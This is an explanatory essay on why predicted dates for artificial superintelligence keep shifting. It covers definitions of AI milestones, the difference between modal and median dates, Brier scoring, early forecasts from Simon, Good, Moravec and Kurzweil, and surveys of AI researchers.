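# Why predicted dates for artificial superintelligence keep moving, and how to judge claims that it is a few years away

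## What is being predicted, and three ways a date can move

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet. Since the 1950s, people have estimated when it, or some lower level of AI, will arrive. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters now publish these estimates, which are usually called timelines.

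In January 2026, the Irish Examiner (*AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*) and The Independent (*AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*) reported that forecasters had pushed back their predicted date for superintelligence to 2034. In November 2026, the defence news site Defense One reported that superintelligence might arrive "as soon as next year" (Croxton 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*).

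The January stories drew on the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model of AI progress. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), had described superintelligence arriving in 2027. Then on 10 November 2026, nine days before Croxton's article, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the group's forecasts sharply earlier. The predicted date appeared to slip by seven years and then return, all in under a year. Some of that movement was real, but the rest came from comparing forecasts of different things.

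### The levels of AI that forecasters have in mind

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most common target and the most loosely defined. It roughly means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, but Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that definitions vary considerably in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work" without specifying which work counts or how much of it is "most". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead require the versatility of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and they give partial scores, with GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term, except as loose shorthand for a set of narrower milestones.

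High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a term from surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defined it as the point at which machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at lower cost. The survey told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Read literally, this is a very high bar, since machines would miss it if people stayed cheaper at even one task. Small changes in wording also shift the forecast a great deal. Respondents' combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but the date was 2116 when the question was about every *occupation* instead of every *task*.

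Transformative AI means AI whose impact on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. A system could have that impact without matching people at everything, and even one that did match them would not be transformative while it was unused. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, prefers the term powerful AI, meaning AI that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works autonomously in millions of copies. That standard is well above most definitions of AGI, but a system could meet it without being ASI.

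For ASI itself the AI Futures Project offers a yardstick: on nearly every cognitive task, the AI must stand twice as far above the best humans as those humans stand above the median professional. The group also tracks several milestones on the way there:

- An Automated Coder is AI for which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose the AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI good enough that a company would choose it alone over the best human research team working without AI.
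- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the top human experts in nearly all cognitive work.

These levels are easy to confuse. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, reported the TED-AI figure correctly but then summarized it as "they predict superintelligence in 2027". But TED-AI only has to match the best experts, while ASI has to far exceed them, and a 35–65% chance is roughly even odds.

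The slip matters because Tadepalli's own first objection turns on the distance between levels. Evidence that AI is automating AI research, he argues, does not show that the resulting systems will master everything else, since progress in other fields may depend on data that is hard to collect. If he is right about that, TED-AI and ASI come later, and the objection does nothing to the date for a Superhuman AI Researcher. (He has separate doubts about how much AI is speeding up research.)

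Even people who follow the subject closely use the term "superintelligence" loosely. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) applies it to both a Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI. He also lists other events that people mean when they give a timeline, including the first large effect on the physical world and the "point of no return", after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, gave a 50% chance that the point of no return would come by 2030. His group now includes that figure in its history of his AGI forecasts.

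A new capability also takes time to change the economy. Sarma and colleagues note that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

### A forecast is a spread of probability

A single year is a poor summary of what most careful forecasters believe. They think arrival is possible in many years and more likely in some than in others. Grace and colleagues, for example, asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by a given year. They fitted a smooth curve to the three points to get that person's full forecast, then averaged the curves.

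The table below is an invented forecast of this kind.

| Year | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 14% | 22% |
| 2029 | 10% | 32% |
| 2030 | 7% | 39% |
| 2031 | 6% | 45% |
| 2032 | 5% | 50% |
| 2033 | 4% | 54% |
| 2034–2040 | 16% | 70% |
| 2041–2060 | 15% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

The mode, or modal year, is the single year the forecaster thinks most likely. Here it is 2028, though the forecaster gives that year only a 14% chance. The median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely, which here is the end of 2032. The median is about four years later than the mode because arrival cannot come earlier than today but might take many decades, and this long tail of late years makes the median later without changing the mode.

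Real forecasts have this lopsided shape too. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The 10% date is five years before his median, and the 90% date is more than fifty years after it. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their modal year when they published, and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

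### What people mean by "pushed back"

Journalists and critics use this phrase for three different events.

Sometimes a predicted date passes without the event happening. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach human-level intelligence by 2010, and they did not. Of the three ways a date can move, this is the only one that tests the forecast against what happened. How much a miss counts against the forecaster depends on how much probability they had put on that date.

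Forecasters sometimes move their median later, even long before the predicted date arrives. In 1999, Moravec had already moved his prediction from 2010 to 2040. Kokotajlo moved his AGI median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because an argument by two other forecasters persuaded him. Forecasters also move their medians earlier. Kokotajlo's went from around 2050 in early 2020 to around 2030 by that November.

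Sometimes a date seems to move because a reader has compared two different quantities, even though forecasters have changed their minds little or not at all. Suppose a newspaper took the invented forecast above and printed its mode, 2028, in the spring and its median, 2032, in the autumn. The predicted date would seem to have moved back four years, although the forecaster had not changed any numbers.

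Something close to this happened in January 2026, when TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology news site, wrote that the AI Futures Project's revision "pushes the expected arrival of superintelligence to 2034". The group objected to this kind of coverage in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), naming The Independent and The Guardian. The old figure, 2027, was a modal year. The new one came from running the model once with every input set to its median value. The result is neither a mode nor quite a median, because a single run with median inputs can give a noticeably different date from the median of many runs with varied inputs. The reports also presented the result as Kokotajlo's view, although the inputs displayed on the group's website were Lifland's.

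Both forecasters did push their dates back. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. Those are delays of about two and a half years and three and a half years, whereas the coverage suggested seven. The AI Futures Project conceded that the mistake was easy to make, since it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode.

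Comparing January's 2034 with November's 2027 has the same problem, this time because the dates refer to different levels of AI. The 2034 date was for ASI, while the 2027 date was for a Superhuman AI Researcher. The group did shorten its forecasts in between, but the difference between those two years doesn't measure by how much.

### How to tell whether a forecast was any good

Scoring a forecast requires a resolution criterion, the stated test that decides whether it came true. The AI Futures Project has a fairly detailed one for TED-AI. The system must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. This is a much better test than "human-level", but it is a thought experiment, so two honest judges could still disagree about whether a system would pass.

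Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where members of the public enter predictions, need a test for AGI that someone can apply. Sarma and colleagues think this makes the platforms' dates too early as forecasts of AGI in the broader sense, because a test narrow enough to check is usually easier to pass.

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. If 20 of the last 100 projects of some type finished on time, 20% is a sensible starting guess for the next one, before looking at its particulars. With AI, it is hard to decide which cases are comparable. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector took two to four decades to follow, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. These two cases give forecasters very different starting points for estimating how fast advanced AI will spread, and neither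 is obviously the wrong choice.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance to each of a hundred events, about thirty of them happen. A single outcome therefore cannot show that a 30% forecast was bad.

The Brier score turns a record like this into a number. For each question, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square it. Then average over all the questions. Lower is better. For a forecast of 30% on something that happens, the score is

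(0.30 − 1)² = 0.49

and if the event does not happen it is 0.09. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster who does worse than that over many questions would have done better to shrug. The score also rewards honesty. A person who really believes the chance is 30% can expect an average of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.25 by saying 10% in order to sound confident.

This helps in reading headlines that say "could" or "may". *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview whose full title says that AI able to overthrow the government could be 12 months away. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave this a probability of 1 in 3, assuming that nobody slows development down. If nobody does and no such AI arrives within the year, he scores about 0.11 on the question. If it does arrive, he scores about 0.44, which is worse, even though most people would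 remember him as having been right.

A forecaster who gives a probability for each year is easier to hold to account than one who names a single year, because each probability can be checked against a yes-or-no outcome when its year ends. But we learn little from the early years. The forecaster in the invented table gave 8% for 2027, so if AGI doesn't arrive that year, the score is 0.0064, which is nearly perfect but would be easy to get. Nobody has a record of getting AGI's date right, because it hasn't arrived, and the forecasters who do have records built them on shorter-term, better-defined questions. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on such questions may not carry over to a vague one many years away.

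## The early forecasts, from Herbert Simon to Ray Kurzweil

Most AI forecasts whose dates have already passed were made in the field's first two decades. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, checked the original texts of many of these forecasts and found that several were vaguer or milder than their reputation. The table lists the best-known early forecasts, along with later ones whose dates are still ahead.

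| Forecaster | Forecast | Date given | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | A computer will "be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | Happened in 1997 |
| Herbert Simon, 1960 | Machines capable of "doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Missed |
| I. J. Good, 1962 | Machines redesign themselves, with "explosive development in science" | 1978 | Missed |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" is "more probable than not" | By 2000 | Missed |
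| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | "Within a generation" | Missed |
| I. J. Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994, give or take ten years | Missed |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Human-level AI on supercomputers, then on personal computers | 2010, then 2030 | First date missed |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | The Singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
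| Hans Moravec, 1999 | Human-level AI | 2040 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Shane Legg, 2001 | 50% chance of human-level AI | 2028 | Open |

### What the founders of the field said

Simon, one of the first AI researchers, made the chess forecast in a talk he published with his collaborator Allen Newell. It came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Arguably, the bigger error was about what chess would lead to. Many researchers of the time believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought, which is one reason they expected everything else to follow soon. But Deep Blue's chess led to very little else. *Kurzweil's The Singularity is Near*, a book review, calls it a "fearsomely specialized" computer.

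Simon's 1960 line about "any work that a man can do" is one of the most quoted forecasts in the field, but Muehlhauser doubts that it was about human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon wrote that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. He was therefore not predicting HLMI, which requires machines to be both better and cheaper at every task. But people would still have a comparative advantage, meaning jobs they do *relatively* well, even if machines were better at everything. Simon did predict that machines would be technically capable of all human work by 1980, and that forecast was wrong.

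Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, was less definite in his own writing. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime"; he died in 2016. Critics cite a much bolder forecast from November 1970, when Life magazine quoted him as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation "made up". The article also misspells the name of Shakey, the robot it is about, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". It describes a scenario in which Shakey roams the moon for months, but according to a later historian, the robot could barely get down a straight corridor. The quotation is too unreliable to count as Minsky's forecast, but his optimistic 1967 statement is genuine.

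Good, a British mathematician and codebreaker, forecast superintelligence itself. His ultraintelligent machine would "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, he thought the main obstacle to matching a baby, and then a baby Newton, would be expense.

Good's dates kept moving. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", a range of 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he expected the explosion of progress in 1978, and by 1970 he expected the ultraintelligent machine in about 1994. Over those eight years, the predicted wait had grown from sixteen years to about twenty-four.

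Smith (2026) recalls in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, expected the Singularity between 2005 and 2030. A 25-year window is easier to get right than a single year, and this one still has four years left.

### How common the optimism was

Most early AI papers gave no date for human-level machines. Muehlhauser suspects that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it, which would make the published record look more optimistic than the field was.

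Some researchers were sceptical, including John Pierce of Bell Labs. At a panel in 1961, John McCarthy, another of AI's founders, told him that Pierce's general picture of computing was "almost completely false". Minsky then offered some bets on what computers would eventually do. Pierce liked the bets but asked, "Will I live so long?" In 1963 Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future".

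The best evidence is a survey that Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported in 1973. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would show adult human intelligence. Only 27% expected it within twenty years, while 32% said twenty to fifty years and 42% said more than fifty. The largest group has been right so far, but more than a quarter of the respondents were badly wrong, too many to dismiss as a few outspoken researchers.

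After about 1973, most researchers stopped expecting human-level AI in the medium term. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. In a collection of 65 forecasts of human-level AI, Muehlhauser found only three that individuals published between 1971 and 1992.

Muehlhauser thinks that if he had studied AI's prospects in the 1960s for under 15 hours, mostly by talking to optimists, he might well have believed them. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially if he had read *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 critique by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. He now considers that critique largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He admits that this is a guess made with hindsight, but AI researchers at the time hardly answered Dreyfus.

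### Dating AI by the power of the brain

In 1961 Minsky thought an IBM 704 might need only more memory to match people in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than that machine. Moravec concluded that lack of computing power was the main obstacle. According to *GATE* (2025), a paper on modelling AI's economic effects, he estimated in 1976 that the brain's visual cortex had 1.6 million times the processing power of the vision programs of the day. If he was right, the founders' machines had been far too weak, and forecasters could use the falling price of computing to predict when powerful enough ones would arrive.

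Moravec and Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, both turned this idea into dates. The calculation goes like this:

1. Estimate how many calculations per second the brain performs. Moravec began with the retina, because vision programs do a comparable job, and scaled up to the whole brain, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains. Kurzweil took about 10¹⁶ signals per second across the brain's synapses and allowed 10³ calculations for each, which gives 10¹⁹. He thought 10¹⁶ would be enough to reproduce what each brain region does without simulating all its parts (*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) sets out the sums).
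2. Find how much computing a fixed sum, such as $1,000, buys today, and how quickly that amount doubles.
3. Work out when it will reach the brain's figure:

   years to wait = doubling time × log₂(computing needed ÷ computing available)

4. Add time for somebody to write the software.

Because the predicted date depends on the logarithm of the brain estimate, even a large change in the estimate moves the date relatively little. Kurzweil's two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, or about ten doublings. If computing power at constant cost doubles every year, the rate given in a review of Kurzweil's book on the website Fourmilab, the larger figure delays the date by about ten years. If it doubles every two years, the delay is about twenty years.

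The weak point is step 4. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, called this kind of argument "Moore's law hence AI". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years. They distinguished "grind", which is progress that comes from lots of work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. Grind is fairly predictable, but insight is not. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, then unsolved, because mathematicians seldom tried to say when someone would prove it. A forecaster who dates AI by hardware therefore has to show that no new insights are needed, and many did not do so. Human-level AI did not exist by 2022, although the hardware that Kurzweil's figures call for already did, according to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*.

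Moravec's forecast moved back ten years, from 2030 to 2040, when measured from his 1988 date for personal computers. His 2010 date, which would make the delay thirty years, was for supercomputers. He also seems to have allowed more time for step 4. In 1998 he expected affordable brain-scale hardware in the 2020s, so his 2040 date left at least a decade for everything else. In 1988 he had apparently expected intelligence to arrive more or less with the hardware, which is how Sarma and colleagues describe the early "hardware parity" argument.

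Kurzweil allowed early on for software to lag behind hardware. In a summary that the blog post *Thoughts on 'The Singularity'* (2005) reproduces, he expected brain-scale hardware for $1,000 by 2020, but the software only around 2030. The absence of human-level AI in 2020 therefore didn't require him to revise his forecast.

Kurzweil's main forecast can't be checked yet, because 2029 is still ahead. He has held to that date for 27 years, which shows consistency but not accuracy. In 2010 he scored his other predictions as 86% accurate, but some independent estimates were much lower, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes. Whether the 2029 forecast is judged correct will also depend heavily on the test used. Kurzweil has said that an AI will "do everything that any human being can do" by then. He also has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that uses a version of the Turing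 test, in which three judges try to tell an AI from three people. An AI could win him the bet and still be far from doing everything a person can.

Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, published a whole probability curve. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016) quotes him giving a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". On the lopsided curve he chose, a log-normal, the median falls between the two, at about 2027. That is a little earlier than the "50% by 2028" that the AI Futures Project attributes to him. His modal year has now passed, but he never thought 2025 was more likely than not. (Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model later changed the method to ask how much computing it would take to *train* a brain-like system.)

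### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala tested this saying. Their database held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range, and then counted the years between the prediction and that year.

Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) were for a date 16 to 25 years ahead. This is a noticeable cluster, but most predictions fell outside it, and predictions were often fifty years apart.

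The paper's better-known finding, that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public dataset had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether the *prediction* rested on expert authority. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups being compared. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and blamed a miscommunication over how he had coded the data.

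Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the forecaster's line of work:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

People working on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose 10 to 25 years, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". They may know more about AGI, but people who think it is close are also more likely to work on it. The cluster looks weaker here than in the original paper, because the same 36% is spread over a wider band of years.

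The sample is also lopsided, since about 70% of the 65 forecasts Muehlhauser examined came from the founders of AI, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Grace's research group, AI Impacts (2015), found that the dates given in surveys tend to be roughly a decade later than those in public statements by similar people, as one would expect if people who predict earlier dates are more eager to announce them.

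AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* identifies a flaw in another of Armstrong and Sotala's arguments. They found that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked about as far ahead as the rest, and inferred that recent predictions probably shared their faults. But suppose that in 1985 some people predicted AI in ten years, some in twenty and some in forty. By 2012 the ten-year and twenty-year predictions would have failed, while the forty-year ones would still be open. Short-range predictions will always be overrepresented among the failures, so comparing the failures with the full set is little help in judging whether forecasters have changed.

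AI Impacts compared predictions made before and after 2000 and found that forecasters in both periods looked a similar number of years ahead. The earliest predictions were an exception, as all six made before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the overall median of thirty years. That would happen by chance about one time in 64.

If forecasters in 1990 and 2010 both said "about thirty years", they may have been ignoring the evidence, but the repeated answer doesn't prove it. Suppose someone's only belief about when AI will arrive is that it has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance of getting through twenty years without it is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so the median is twenty years away. If AI still hasn't arrived ten years later, the same calculation gives the same answer. This person could say "twenty years" forever without contradiction, although they would have learned nothing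 from a decade of research.

### Predicting AI just in time

Some critics suspect that forecasters pick the date they would like. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, proposed the Maes–Garreau law, which states that people predict exciting technologies for about the latest date at which they would still be alive to enjoy them. The MIT researcher Pattie Maes had collected predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds into computers, and each date matched the year the forecaster would turn seventy. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that nobody kept her data.

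The law doesn't hold for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate life expectancy for the people behind 55 predictions, and only 12 of those predictions (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the law were true, older people should also expect AI much sooner than younger people, but AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, practically zero. AI Impacts suggests that the law may still hold for uploading, since uploading might save the forecaster's life and human-level AI might not.

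Kelly's own search supports only the weaker claim that many people, like Minsky in 1961, expect the Singularity within their lifetime. But any 33-year-old who predicts something within thirty years is predicting it within their likely lifetime, so this is poor evidence of wishful thinking.

### The comparison with fusion power

In October 2026, the economist John Quiggin published a post called *The Singularity has been postponed*, with the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". Experts have said for seventy years that fusion is twenty years away, according to Recomendo's *Prospects of fusion energy*. Donovan (2025), a longtime supporter of fusion, draws the same parallel in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* and recognises the assurances that utopia is "just one round of investment away".

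Quiggin's underlying argument is more about economics than dates. The post reprints his review of Kurzweil's 2005 book, first published as John Q (2005), *Singularity draft review*. He thought only Kurzweil's appeal to Moore's law deserved to be taken seriously, and he asked how ever-cheaper computing would affect the economy. The answer depends on how much more computing people buy as its price falls. If they buy more than twice as much when the price halves, computing takes a growing share of the economy, and growth speeds up. If they buy less than that, computing becomes almost free and the rest of the economy carries on as before. Quiggin was "unconvinced" that the Singularity was near, but he refused to rule it out.

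He returned to the argument in late November, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). He wrote that AI would take over the economy if superintelligent agents became a reality, or might instead radically transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely alone. He found the second outcome "a bit more plausible", but added that "no one can tell for sure".

The most careful early forecasters did not keep saying "twenty years away", which is the best reply to the comparison with fusion. Kurzweil's date was thirty years away when he chose it and is now about three years away. Legg's was 27 years away and is now about two. The AI Futures Project thinks Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg look good compared with what their contemporaries would probably have said, and calls the record of brain-based dating "surprisingly good". That judgement partly depends on the group's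 own expectation that AGI will arrive fairly soon, which is in dispute. If AGI arrives in 2060, Kurzweil and Legg will have been wrong by three decades.

AI also differs from fusion in being useful before it is finished. It already writes software despite falling short of human level, whereas a fusion reactor that nearly works produces no electricity to sell. But early usefulness has misled people before. By 1986 an expert system called R1 was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by configuring orders for computers, yet expert systems did not lead to human-level AI. A 1982 article in Fortune had already described the "first-step fallacy", the mistake of thinking that because a simple program works, the same approach will eventually produce an intelligent one. R1 could only configure computers, whereas a single AI model can now work on both software and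 mathematics. That breadth is a better reason than R1's savings were to think that AI is getting closer to human level.

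## What surveys of AI researchers predicted, and which way their dates moved

Simon, Moravec and Kurzweil chose to announce their dates, but surveys also include researchers who would never have volunteered one. In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues emailed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them replied. Her team repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions, and an overlapping team ran a similar one in 2019.

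### How the dates moved

Earlier surveys tended to give earlier dates, and researchers' predictions moved later during the 2010s. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found that experts typically gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by some point between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) identified 19 surveys going back to 1972. Most of the surveys' combined dates fell between 2035 and 2050, but in those from 2016 onwards the usual range was 2040 to 2070.

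The table shows the large surveys up to 2023.

| Year | Respondents | Response rate | What machines must do | 50% date | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2019 | 524, with 296 usable sets of forecasts | 20% | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 | 41 years |
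| 2022 | 738 | 17% | Same as 2016 | 2060 | 38 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Same as 2016 | 2047 | 24 years |

The 2019 date is almost identical to the 2016 one, but Zhang and colleagues asked about an easier target, which should have an earlier date. A fairer comparison comes from 49 participants in the 2016 survey who answered the original question again. Their combined date moved back 14 years, from 2062 to 2076, in just over three years. With so few people, the change was not statistically significant and may be noise.

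The predicted date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait shrank by about a year each year. If researchers had still predicted a 45-year wait in 2022, their date would have moved to 2067.

The predicted date then moved 13 years earlier in about 14 months. Grace and colleagues had widened their invitations from two publication venues to six, which could have changed the result, but the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two, NeurIPS and ICML, gave answers very similar to those of the full group. The most obvious cause is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the two surveys, although we can't tell from the answers why opinion changed.

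Respondents' dates for specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved less. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for the other 11, with an average shift of one year. The 2023 dates were later than the 2016 dates for 15 of 18 tasks, yet researchers in 2023 expected machines to master everything sooner than researchers in 2016 had. These two changes are hard to reconcile.

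### What the surveys imply about superintelligence

None of these dates is for ASI. HLMI is harder than ASI in one way, because it includes physical work. Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI Impacts Survey* that the definition covers "all tasks, period". An AI could far exceed the best humans at every cognitive task and still fall short of HLMI because nobody had built a robot that could wire a house. HLMI is easier in another way, because machines only have to do better than human workers, not far surpass the best of them.

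In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Counting from 2047, that makes superintelligence more likely than not by 2077. This sum is crude because it combines answers to separate questions, but it shows that the typical researcher did not expect superintelligence soon after HLMI.

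Respondents were more open to a fast takeoff when they judged the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

In the 2023 forecast, HLMI also had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, only four years after the survey. Anyone who cites the 2047 date to dismiss a nearer one is leaving out that chance.

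### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

In 2023 the HLMI date came from 1,714 respondents. Another 774 answers gave a combined date of 2116 for "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, and the two dates should be close. But they were 75 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

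Sarma and colleagues say that full automation is later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. That is a misreading, since both definitions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". (Language models did most of the drafting of the RAND review, with human researchers checking facts and revising.)

The order of the questions is a likelier explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured one of the hardest jobs to automate will probably choose a late date for automating all jobs. In addition, only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues say they do not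 know what explains the gap.

A question's wording can even change which way the predicted date seems to move. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for full automation went from 2136 to 2164, while the date for HLMI went from 2061 to 2060, so a journalist could have used the same survey to report either a 28-year delay or almost no change.

Predicted dates also depend on how people are asked to state their uncertainty. Half the respondents chose the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. The other half gave a probability for each of three horizons, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled forecast would give consistent answers in either format. In 2023 the people who chose years put HLMI 17 years away, and the people who chose probabilities put it 34 years away. The headline date of 2047 therefore combines forecasts of about 2040 and 2057.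 Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2019, when the expected wait was 57% shorter among people who chose years than among those who chose probabilities.

These effects make any single date unreliable, but they don't explain the shift between 2022 and 2023, because both surveys used the same mix of questions. Even the 34-year wait was shorter than the combined wait from 2022.

The analyst's choices add some uncertainty too. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that fitting and combining the respondents' curves both take judgement. When Zhang's team reanalysed the 2016 answers with a different method, the date moved from 2061 to 2058, a small change compared with the effects of wording. The curves also assume that HLMI will arrive eventually, which doesn't suit respondents who think it might not. In 2023, Grace's team entered "never"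 as 100 million years.

### Scoring the 2016 milestones

Nobody can check the HLMI dates yet, but the 2016 respondents also gave dates for 32 narrower milestones. In 2023, two years before he co-wrote *AI 2027*, the writer Scott Alexander compared the median date for each milestone with what had happened. His essay, *Through a Glass Darkly*, appeared in the magazine Asterisk.

Respondents had been too early as often as too late, on six milestones each. They predicted 2023 for AI writing a good high-school history essay and 2019 for AI playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, and Alexander judged both dates exactly right. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would by then beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, and it hadn't.

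Alexander distrusts this score because respondents predicted dates that were too late when Grace's team repeated the questions in 2022. By his count, nine milestones arrived earlier than the new respondents expected, and none arrived on time or later. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving that early.

AI had already reached some of those milestones before the survey. A program called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected that milestone in 2027. They may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, and taken the question to mean something harder. This can't explain their predictions for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed, which they had expected to take four to ten years. Respondents also had little idea which tasks AI would master first. The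 correlation between the predicted and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

Alexander suggests that respondents choose a wait that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, and choose about the same wait whenever they are asked. If six years sounds reasonable, people asked in 2016 will say 2022, and people asked in 2022 will say 2028. If the event happens in 2023, the first group will look much more accurate than the second, though neither knew more than the other.

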